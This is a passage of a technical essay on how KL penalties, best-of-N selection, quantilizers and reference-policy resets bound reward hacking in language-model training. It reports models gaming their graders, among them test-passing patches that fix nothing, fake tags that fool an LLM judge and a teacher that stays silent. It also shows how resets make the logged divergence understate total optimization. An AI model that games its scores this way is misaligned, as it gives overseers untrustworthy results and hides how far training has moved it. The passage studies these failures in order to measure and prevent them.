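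With an average score of 0.8, the cap falls to about 55. How much more likely an exploit becomes depends on how far its score is above ordinary scores, measured in units of β. Suppose π₀ produces an exploit one time in a million, the exploit scores 1, and β = 0.05. If every other answer scores 0, the ideal solution produces the exploit 99.8% of the time. That rate drops to 1% if the other answers score 0.54, and to about 0.005% if they score 0.8. The same penalty therefore gives weak protection on a hard task where honest answers score badly.

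The form of the score also matters. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is itself the tilted distribution for a reward equal to the logarithm of an answer's quantile, with a penalty of β = 1/(N−1). With β = 0.05, N is 21, so the ratio cap is 21 instead of 490 million. On the log-quantile scale, the median answer is only 0.69 below the best possible one, and an answer at the 95th percentile is only 0.05 below. An exploit therefore can't score far above competing answers, however extreme its raw score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their reward more robust to hacking.

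Tilting also makes it possible to say when adding the two divergences understates the total. For a tilted π₁, log(π₁/π₀) is just r/β minus a constant, so the split becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_1)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r]}{\beta}.$$

The last term is the improvement in the average proxy score from selection, divided by β. Selecting on the training score makes this term positive, so the total KL divergence exceeds the sum of the divergences for the two steps. This agrees with what van Erven and Harremoës call the Pythagorean inequality. In its KL form, if π₁ is the closest distribution to π₀ within a convex set, then KL(π‖π₀) ≥ KL(π‖π₁) + KL(π₁‖π₀) for every π in that set. The distributions whose average score is at least π₁'s form a convex set, and the tilted π₁ is its closest member to π₀.

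The excess can be much larger than one nat, its limit in the best-of-m case. Suppose scores under π₀ follow a standard normal distribution and β is 1/3. Tilting then shifts the distribution up by three standard deviations without narrowing it, which puts π₁ 4.5 nats from π₀. Best-of-16 sampling from π₁ raises the mean score by another 1.77 standard deviations and puts the final system 1.84 nats from π₁. The two divergences add up to 6.3 nats, but the final system is 11.6 nats from π₀.

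The tilted distribution is an ideal that real training may not reach. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a class of models can represent from those an optimizer can find within its budget. An exploit with a probability of one in a million needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of appearing at least once, and training can't directly reinforce it if it never appears. The model may still learn the exploit gradually, through more common answers that use part of it. DeepSWE, however, was trained without a KL penalty, so even the ideal cap of $e^{1/\beta}$ doesn't apply to it.

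### An exploit that training makes ordinary

A single exploit is enough to separate the two ways of using the cost bound. Suppose that one kind of patch makes the tests report success without fixing the bug. It gets the highest proxy score of all and has a cost of 1, and every other patch has a cost of 0. The original distribution π₀ produces it one time in a million. Training on the proxy score raises this to 1%, a 10,000-fold increase, which the tilted optimum also gives when ordinary patches score 0.54 and β is 0.05. The system then returns the best of 16 attempts. The exploit wins whenever it appears, which happens with probability

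$$1-(1-0.01)^{16}=14.9\%.$$

The divergences in the table count only two outcomes, the exploit and everything else.

| System | Probability of the exploit | Divergence from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Best-of-16 from π₀ | 0.0016% | 0.00003 |
| π₁ | 1% | 0.08 |
| Best-of-16 from π₁ | 14.9% | 1.63 |

The cost bound relative to π₁ is 16 times 1%, or 16%, and the true cost is just below it. Multiplying π₀'s cost by 16 would have given a valid bound before training, but it now gives 0.0016%, and the true cost is more than 9,000 times that.

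The training run would probably have looked harmless, because its divergence of 0.08 nats is tiny next to OpenAI's figure of roughly 10 nats for reinforcement learning. The log of a 10,000-fold increase is 9.2, but the divergence multiplies that log by the probability, which is only 1%, so the increase contributes 0.09 nats. The slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts 0.01. Selection raises the probability to 14.9%, and the same log then contributes 1.37 nats.

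Counting only two outcomes, selection moves the distribution just 0.27 nats from π₁, so training and selection add up to 0.35 nats, less than a quarter of the true 1.63. Selection also changes which ordinary patches the system returns. If training didn't change the relative proportions of those patches and no single patch is common, including them brings the total to about 3.2 nats.

Wahi's bound shows why a divergence of 0.08 nats deserves more attention. If errors in the score lie within an interval of width M, a divergence of d nats can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). For an error of either 0 or 1 and d = 0.08, the bound allows an increase of up to 20 percentage points, compared with one percentage point in the example.

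Even a correct distance from π₀ would not determine how much harm the system does, because harm also depends on the direction of the change. Wahi demonstrates this with three equally likely answers, of which the proxy overrates only the second. Moving to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% takes 0.28 nats and makes the overrated answer less common, while moving to 33%, 40% and 27% takes only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as much, and makes it more common. Training on the score itself is a reason to expect a shift toward overrated answers, but we can't detect that shift from the number of nats.

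### When training leaves the bound usable

Training does not always raise a sampler's expected cost. A sampler that has learned to fix bugs, for example, may delete fewer records than the one it started from. To account for training, the limit computed from π₀ must be multiplied by the expected cost under π₁ divided by the expected cost under π₀. This ratio is 10,000 in the exploit example. If it is 1 or less, the original limit still holds, however large the KL divergence between the two samplers.

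The factor is exactly 1 if the answers that training favours are no more or less costly than the rest. More precisely, let w(y) be π₁(y)/π₀(y). If w and the cost are uncorrelated under π₀, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c],$$

because w averages 1. Training a coding model to write its explanations in French could move it a long way from π₀ and leave the risk to customer records where it was.

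If average cost never rises as the score rises, and training never favours a lower-scoring answer over a higher-scoring one, training on the score can lower expected cost but can't raise it. The score doesn't have to be numerically correct. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n with that proxy can't systematically lower true reward.

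This condition is hard to check because it has to hold at the very top of the ranking. In the exploit example, the score is perfectly reliable for 99.9999% of π₀'s output. A developer who checked a few thousand patches from π₀ would find that higher scores never went with higher cost, and would conclude that training was safe.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system that supports the objection. The researchers trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a proof generator by reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores. For the hardest problems, they also selected proofs by the same kind of score. The system began with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It kept the 64 highest-scoring proofs, used the criticisms to write improved versions, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed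 all 64 checks.

This is far more pressure than you would expect from the number of candidates, and the best-of-n formula doesn't apply, because later proofs depend on feedback about earlier ones. Yet the results held up when mathematical experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. They gave the system 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

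Shao and colleagues put much of their work into keeping the score accurate as the generator improved. They found that the verifier could earn full reward for a correct score while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so they trained a second model to check its criticisms. They also retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard for it to judge. But the evidence that the final proofs were sound came from experts, and no bound measured from the generator could have supplied it. Proofs are also a favourable case, because they have definite standards of correctness and experts can apply them to every answer that matters.

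The remaining case is training on one score and selecting on another. π₁ then counts as an original distribution for the second score, but its expected cost may still be higher than π₀'s. Whether selection makes the exploit learned in training more or less common depends on how highly the second score rates it.

The sampler in the example writes the exploit 1% of the time. If the second score ranks the exploit below every honest patch, best-of-16 returns it only when all 16 attempts use it, which practically never happens. If the second score doesn't depend on whether a patch uses the exploit, best-of-16 returns it 1% of the time. If the second score has the same flaw as the first, that rate rises to 14.9%, as it would if the developer had used one score for both training and selection.

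A separately built scorer therefore protects only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the original scorer. Wahi warns that a panel of varied evaluators can share a bias, such as one toward long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimization against the panel can expose their shared blind spots. Two independently written test suites for the same project can also share a blind spot if both omit the case that the exploit breaks.

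## Reference policies in current training and what resetting them does

Reinforcement learning runs often log the policy's KL divergence from a *reference policy*, the model that the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards. This is not always the policy's distance from π₀. In some recent runs, the reference policy had no training on the score, but in others it was a copy of the policy made partway through training on that score. Some runs had no reference policy.

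### What published runs measure from

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that developers training on human preferences "almost always" take the reference from the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The divergence from that reference then covers the whole reinforcement learning run. The paper adds that newer algorithms such as GRPO still use a fixed reference. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

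At least one well-known GRPO run replaced its reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The KL penalty strength β was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps and raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because of the replacements, the KL divergence from the current reference covers at most the latest 400 steps, which is under 4% of the run. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same β and replacement schedule.

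Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach at NVIDIA in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, with β = 0.0001, and replaced the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems and judge their own solutions. They made 16 passes through the data and replaced the reference after every four.

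Other developers drop the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and Kimi K2 as one whose developers kept it. DeepSWE, the coding agent from the first section, also had no penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that use tools while reasoning, includes a KL term in its training objective but lists β as 0.0. A run without the penalty doesn't need to load a reference model, so it may never produce a divergence figure.

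GRPO's other safeguard, clipping, does not replace the penalty. It removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set factor in one update. The ratio in *DeepTool*'s formula compares the policy with itself just before the update, although the paper presents clipping as a way to prevent deviation from the reference policy. Each update starts from the probability the last one produced, so increases can compound. Liu and colleagues clip increases at a factor of 1.4, and 21 such increases in a row would make an answer more than 1,000 times as likely.

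### What happens at a reset

A run with a KL penalty keeps two sets of weights. The policy changes with every update, and the reference stays frozen. For each sampled answer, the training program divides the reference's probability by the policy's to get a ratio ρ. DeepSeek-AI and Liu and colleagues both estimate the divergence by averaging

$$\rho-\log\rho-1$$

over the sampled answers, and the program subtracts β times this average from the training objective.

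At a reset, the developer copies the policy's current weights into the reference. Liu and colleagues also restart the optimizer, which discards the running averages it uses to size its updates. The policy's weights stay the same, so it gives the same answers and is as far from π₀ as before. But ρ is now 1 for every answer, and the estimate is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. From then on, the penalty pulls the policy towards the copy's behavior, including any exploit the copy has learned.

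*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) automates resetting the reference for a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Every 100 steps, the program estimates the divergence from recent batches and replaces the reference if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The reported divergence therefore returns to zero soon after it passes the threshold, however far the model has moved in total.

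### Five stages at β = 0.1

The previous section gave the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the proxy score. If every stage between resets reaches this ideal, the second stage applies the factor to the result of the first, and so on. As Ackermann and colleagues show, after k stages the policy is

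$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is also the ideal result of a single stage with penalty β/k, measured from the first reference. Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.02. As k grows, the effective penalty goes to zero and the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs.

Suppose that proxy scores under π₀ follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each stage at β = 0.1 raises the mean by 0.1, or one standard deviation, and moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference. After five stages the mean is 0.7. The logged divergence has risen from 0 to 0.5 nats in each stage, and these five peaks add up to only 2.5 nats. The true divergence from π₀ is 12.5 nats, because for a shifted bell curve it grows with the square of the shift.

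If the developer then uses the same score to select the best of 16 answers, the final system is about 23 nats from π₀, but adding the formula's 1.84 nats to the last figure in the log gives only 2.3 nats.

The log is even more misleading when an exploit is rare. Suppose π₀ produces the exploit one time in a million, and the exploit scores 1 while every other answer scores 0.5. Each stage then multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^5$, or about 148.

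| Stage | Probability of the exploit at the end | Divergence from the current reference (nats) | Divergence from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.40 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.002 | 13.8 |

In the fifth stage the logged KL never rises above 0.002 nats, because the policy was already using the exploit almost every time at the start of the stage. A developer who kept the readings from every stage would notice the jump in the third, but from the last stage alone they would conclude that training had barely changed the model.

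Real stages may stop well short of the ideal. If all 26 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's stages had reached it, the effective β would have been about 0.00004, but 400 steps per stage may not be enough. When stages stop early, β/k no longer describes the result, and even then the log leaves out everything before the last reset.

### Why developers reset

Developers reset the reference so that training can continue. DeepSeek-AI explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that ordinary training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. It describes this stall as the motivation for ProRL, another 2025 paper on resets by Liu and colleagues.

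In *Scaling Up RL*, validation scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the first run was extended. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings and the scores improved again. Over all eight runs, the model gained 14.7 percentage points in maths and 13.9 in coding. The reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so the recovery doesn't show which was responsible. The paper still reports that a small penalty was useful for stability and for keeping the model's answers varied.

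*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared two references. With the original base model as the reference, performance declined during training and sometimes collapsed. With the current student model as the reference, training was stable in all three settings tested. Using the current student also saves memory, since the program doesn't have to keep a separate frozen model.

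Pan and colleagues describe a reset as releasing the "KL budget". They observed that the reward and the divergence both nearly stopped growing late in training, and they explain this with the entropy inequality from an earlier section. It states that the average reward is at most the divergence from the reference plus $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r}]$. The second term is constant while the reference is fixed, so if the divergence stops growing, this upper limit stops rising too. Replacing the reference resets the divergence to zero and lets it grow again.

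The inequality is correct, but it can't be what limits the reward once the divergence is above one nat. Rewards in this experiment run from 0 to 1, so the second term is never negative, and from one nat onward the inequality's limit is at or above the highest possible reward. The penalty is a simpler explanation, because training stops improving the score when the added penalty would exceed the gain in reward. Resetting the reference removes the penalty for the distance already covered. With β = 0.01 and four stages, the ideal result is the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.0025.

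The resets did help on test problems. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Model size | Judging its own answers, fixed reference | With resets | Solving problems, fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78.1% | 79.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| 3 billion | 70.8% | 77.0% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| 7 billion | 71.1% | 73.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |

This experiment used known correct answers for both the reward and the test results, so it provides little evidence about scores that a model can exploit. It also did not include a comparison run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, which might do as well, based on the arithmetic.

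### Resets against a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues made that comparison with a reward model that could be wrong. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on its labels for about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They then trained four language models with GRPO, with and without a reset every 200 steps, tuning β separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

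| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1B Pythia model, no fixed penalty β matched the gold score that resets achieved. Another experiment kept the first reference and lowered the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where resets would have happened. This schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets, even though it has the same theoretical optimum as resetting at each stage.

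In another test they compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which is 0.3 divided by five. After 1,200 steps the proxy scores were similar, as the arithmetic predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. The match is approximate, because 1,200 steps at 200 per stage make six stages, which correspond to β = 0.05. The formula for the ideal result ignores the path that training takes, so it can't explain why two policies with similar proxy scores differed in true quality.

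Their explanation is based on how sensitive the proxy score is to small changes in the model. At the start of each stage, the score rose quickly and the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, became large. After the score levelled off, the gradients shrank, small random changes to the model's weights lowered the proxy score less, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model about the policy's current answers. Each new stage therefore began in a region where the proxy was more accurate. Longer stages generally worked better, which fits this account because the proxy's accuracy improved after the score had stopped rising.

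The paper supports this explanation with a proof, but the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models produce discrete text. The paper also notes that the proxy can be wrong even in a region that is insensitive to small changes.

Resets helped less on a second task, general instruction following, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. They beat an ordinary KL penalty 17.4% to 16.9% for the smallest model, but lost 27.1% to 27.6% and 49.2% to 52.8% for the two larger ones. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the middle model with new reward models, resets won in one case out of three, the one with the most accurate reward model. Penalizing large gradients directly did better than resets for all three model sizes.

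The same paper shows that training without a penalty is risky when the grader is easy to fool. On school-level maths problems with a rule-based check of the answer, which was hard to fool, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. When a small language model judged the answers instead, training without a penalty lowered the score from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. The models trained without a penalty had learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

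### The case for keeping the first reference

Each reset changes what the KL figure measures and weakens the anchor to the first model. After five stages of ideal optimization, the effective penalty for moving away from that model is a fifth of β. A developer who wants to keep the anchor can leave the reference fixed and either raise β or stop training earlier.

That choice can lower quality. In the summarization experiment, even a well-tuned fixed penalty did much worse than resets for three of the four models. But that experiment had a gold model to measure true quality. A developer without one can't tell from the proxy score whether a reset led to better answers or more exploitation.

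Work on diffusion models gives another reason for a fixed anchor. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes divergence from the pretrained model throughout training, more strongly for samples with high rewards, to prevent late drift into loopholes in the reward model. According to the paper, if a fixed reference produces poor samples, a strong penalty pulls the trained model towards them, so the method uses a version of the pretrained model with better sampling as its anchor.

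DeepSeek-AI relied on other protections. For reasoning tasks, it avoided learned reward models, which it had found prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This limits the number of steps taken against a flawed score, and resetting the reference policy doesn't restart that count.

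The summarization results are good evidence that distance from the initial model is not harmful in itself. A model can improve while moving far from it, and penalizing divergence from an early reference can prevent useful learning. But divergence since the last reset doesn't measure the total pressure on the score, even when the resets improved the model. Developers who reset the reference can still measure the total KL divergence from the initial model. Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold scores against it, including for runs that reset the reference for the penalty.

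### Checkpoints called "base"

Measuring from the first reference gives the distance from π₀ only if that model had no earlier training on the score, and calling it a "base" model doesn't guarantee this. Pan and colleagues list Qwen2.5 base models as their starting points, but the two smaller ones had trouble producing answers in the required format. Before reinforcement learning, those two were therefore fine-tuned for 20 steps on 5,000 correct responses from the 7-billion-parameter model's training run. The "initial base model policy" of Liu and colleagues was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek-AI distilled from its reasoning models, which had been trained with rewards for correct maths and code. DeepSeek-R1's first fine-tuning data also came partly from answers by the reward-trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers kept answers that were correct and readable, then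 had people and another model rewrite them. None of these papers reports that an exploit passed from one model to the next, and 20 steps of fine-tuning may have taught little beyond the format. But in each case, the first reference had already learned from outputs shaped by a similar reward, and a KL divergence measured from it does not include that influence.

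## Which distribution to measure from

A developer who claims that a system is only lightly optimized has to choose a *baseline*, the distribution to measure from. The choice can decide the result, because the KL divergence of any system from itself is zero nats.

Four tests help to judge a baseline. It should be independent of the proxy score's errors, as the reward-blind condition of Aouad and colleagues requires. If it already favours answers that the score overrates, a divergence measured from it leaves out that part of the error. Its expected cost should be known, since a cost bound multiplies that cost by a ratio. One should be able to compute how much more likely the final system is to give an answer than the baseline is. The baseline should also be fixed before optimization starts, because a developer who can change it afterwards can reduce the reported divergence to zero.

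None of the candidates passes every test.

| Baseline | Independent of the score's errors | Known cost | Computable ratio | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Usually | Sometimes, from records | No | Yes |
| A model that imitates people | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| The checkpoint before training on the score | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The answers on which the score was checked | Depends on who wrote them | Only the score's average error | Only if a saved model wrote them | Yes |
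| The current sampler, with its cost measured | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A twin trained without the score | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| A uniform or description-length measure | Yes | No | Only if uniform | Yes |

### Human behaviour and its imitators

Taylor suggests human behaviour as the base, and MIRI describes the resulting quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. This base works best for tasks that people have done long enough to leave records of what went wrong. Programmers who wrote their patches before a checklist existed can't have learned its flaws. But if their pay had depended on the score, they might have learned to game it, as some teachers do when their pay depends on test results.

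Nobody can compute the probability that a person would have written a particular patch, so in practice a model trained on human work has to substitute for the human distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Asking for an unusually capable person gives stronger answers, but that prompt also selects among answers. If one author in a thousand fits the description, the prompt can make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer to the prompted model can raise that factor to 10,000, but the 1/q bound covers only the quantilizer's factor of 10.

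The post also warns that drawing many samples raises the chance of getting something non-human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. One commenter is more worried that the training text may not have been safe.

If an imitator predicts one person's action with near certainty, a quantilizer has almost nothing to choose between. Predicting many people, or the same person in slightly different circumstances, would restore some variety.

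### Why a limit measured from an imitator can fail

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL limit measured from a model trained to imitate people may not keep a system close to those people. Imitation training keeps the people's divergence from the model small, and the KL limit keeps the system's divergence from the model small, but neither controls the system's divergence from the people.

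Suppose people never delete customer records, but the imitator does so one time in a thousand. The KL divergence of people's behavior from the imitator's is only 0.001 nats. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes deletes records. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the imitator could delete records up to 10% of the time.

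Better training would reduce this error in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it can't do so in new ones. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave. The starting weight halves for every additional bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event happens, and then maximize the reward. Before the event, it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so data from that period can't favour one over the other.

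If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator gives this kind of behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-30}$. A system that waits for the event and then maximizes the reward therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 30 log 2, or 20.8 nats. Over 10,000 actions, that is about 0.002 nats per action. More data helps only because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

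They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played both teacher and student in a conversation. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They capped the teacher's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and shorter turns fitted more rewards into the transcript. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because continuing the silence added little once it had begun. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified model's conversations above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

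With a budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something that Mixtral would do in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind such a model. If they are right, the teacher with the 10-nat budget is more than 10 nats from human conversation. They also found that empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch total divergence.

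The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour that a learned base fails to rule out. It doesn't show whether high-reward strategies are generally simple, because silence was both simple and well rewarded here. The resulting silent teacher is also not a catastrophe, and the theorem describes an imitator that nobody can build.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible. If the true description of the people is among those hypotheses, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the people's real probability. A KL limit or ratio cap measured from the imitator then also holds relative to the people, and the system never does anything they would never do. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability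 the system asks a person for help.

No practical version exists. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse that where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

### The checkpoint before training on the score

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* proposed using a language model from before any reinforcement learning as the trusted distribution. This baseline is easy to work with because its weights don't change, and a developer who keeps them can compute any answer's probability under both this model and the model after reinforcement learning.

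But a model can share a score's errors without having been trained on that score. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy reward models and the reference policy all came from the Qwen3 family. Related models may share a misconception, and the sampler would then tend to write a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. Checkpoints called "base" may also have learned from models trained on a similar reward.

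Sampling can't find the largest ratio between two models with certainty, since the answer that has it may never appear. It can still support a bound. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers from the final system, and the largest increase over the checkpoint is a factor of R. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the system's answers have a larger factor. If cost is never above 1 and the checkpoint's expected cost is $k_0$, then the final system's expected cost is at most

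$$R\,k_0+0.003.$$

It is hard to establish that $k_0$ is low enough. If R is 1,000, the developer has to know that the checkpoint fails less than once in 100,000 answers just to keep the first term below 1%. A low $k_0$ may also mean only that the checkpoint is weak. A model that can't write a working patch probably can't write a convincing fake either, so its low failure rate is weak evidence about a more capable model trained from it.

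The checkpoint also has to stay fixed. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the fairly good biology research it produces gets better over time. A quantilizer built on the latest version would satisfy its 1/q bound at every step, but the bound would be relative to a distribution that moved steadily away from the human-written text it started with.

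### The distribution on which the score was checked

A reward model's accuracy is always an accuracy on particular answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* makes this explicit by averaging the squared error over answers from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\hat r(y)-r^*(y)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy score and $r^*$ is the true reward. The average says little about answers that the reference policy rarely writes. *Coverage* describes how well the reference policy represents some better policy π* that a developer would like to match:

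$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

C is the average factor by which π* raises the probability of the answers it gives, compared with the reference policy. C is 1 if π* is identical to the reference policy, and 100 if π* samples only from the top 1% of that policy's answers. A high C means that π* relies on answers that are rare in the data used to check the score.

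The paper proves that for any selection method, there are cases where the method's true reward falls short of that of π* by at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.125.

Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the average squared error after selection is at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the average size is 0.2 for 16 candidates and 0.5 for 100. For 400 candidates it reaches 1, the full range of a score between 0 and 1.

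The paper constructs examples where this growth occurs, with best-of-N falling short of a well-covered π* by at least √N·ε, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller N reduces the effect of errors but makes the pool less likely to contain a good answer. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible methods reach order ε. If ε is 0.001, those are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

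The paper's alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where β sets the strength of selection and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now rises in proportion to its score, where the usual KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no answer becomes more than 21 times as likely, compared with up to 490 million times under the ideal KL solution. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. In a test on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while the new method held its gains.

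All these results measure ε on the policy that supplies the candidates. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues met this condition because the reference policy had written the responses used to train the proxies. If a developer trains the sampler further, ε still describes the old sampler, so the calculation must include the factor between the old and new samplers. The developer can compute that factor only if a saved model wrote the checked answers, because human answers and outputs from several unidentified models have no known probabilities.

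### The current sampler with a measured cost

A developer can also accept the trained sampler as the baseline and measure its failure rate with a check that was not used in training. How the sampler was trained then doesn't matter, because the ratio cap for best-of-n holds regardless of what caused a failure.

But it takes a lot of checking to rule out rare failures. To show that best-of-16 fails less than once in a million, the developer has to show that the sampler fails less than once in 16 million. If m independent draws contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about log 20/m, so

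$$m=\frac{16\,\log 20}{10^{-6}}\approx 48\text{ million}.$$

Checking one draw per second without a break would take about a year and a half. If one draw failed, the developer would need about 76 million draws to support the same claim.

Testing the final system directly requires fewer inspections. Three million clean answers from best-of-16 would support the same claim at the same confidence. The system would still have to generate 48 million candidates, but inspectors would check only the answers it returned. But this result applies only to the score in use, whereas a clean record for the sampler covers any rule that returns one of 16 independent draws.

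The check also has to be reliable. If it misses half of all failures, the required number of draws doubles to 96 million. If it always misses one type of failure, no number of draws is enough. The limit applies only to the mix of tasks the draws came from, and further training makes the measurement out of date.

This baseline is of no use for measuring how much optimization has taken place, because it leaves out all earlier training.

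### A twin trained without the score

Divergence from the original checkpoint includes changes unrelated to the score. To exclude them, a developer could measure from a second copy of the checkpoint, trained with the same prompts, number of steps and settings, but with a signal that carries no information about the score. One way to produce such a signal is to randomly shuffle the scores among each prompt's answers.

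Suppose that training shifts writing style by two standard deviations and the score by one, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. The trained sampler is then 2.5 nats from the checkpoint. A twin with only the style shift would be 0.5 nats from the trained sampler, which is the part due to the score.

Real changes would be harder to separate. Training one twin doubles the compute, and the developer would need several to know how much difference to expect, because two runs with the same score can produce different models by chance. Shuffling the signal also changes what the model writes during training, which changes the answers it learns from later.

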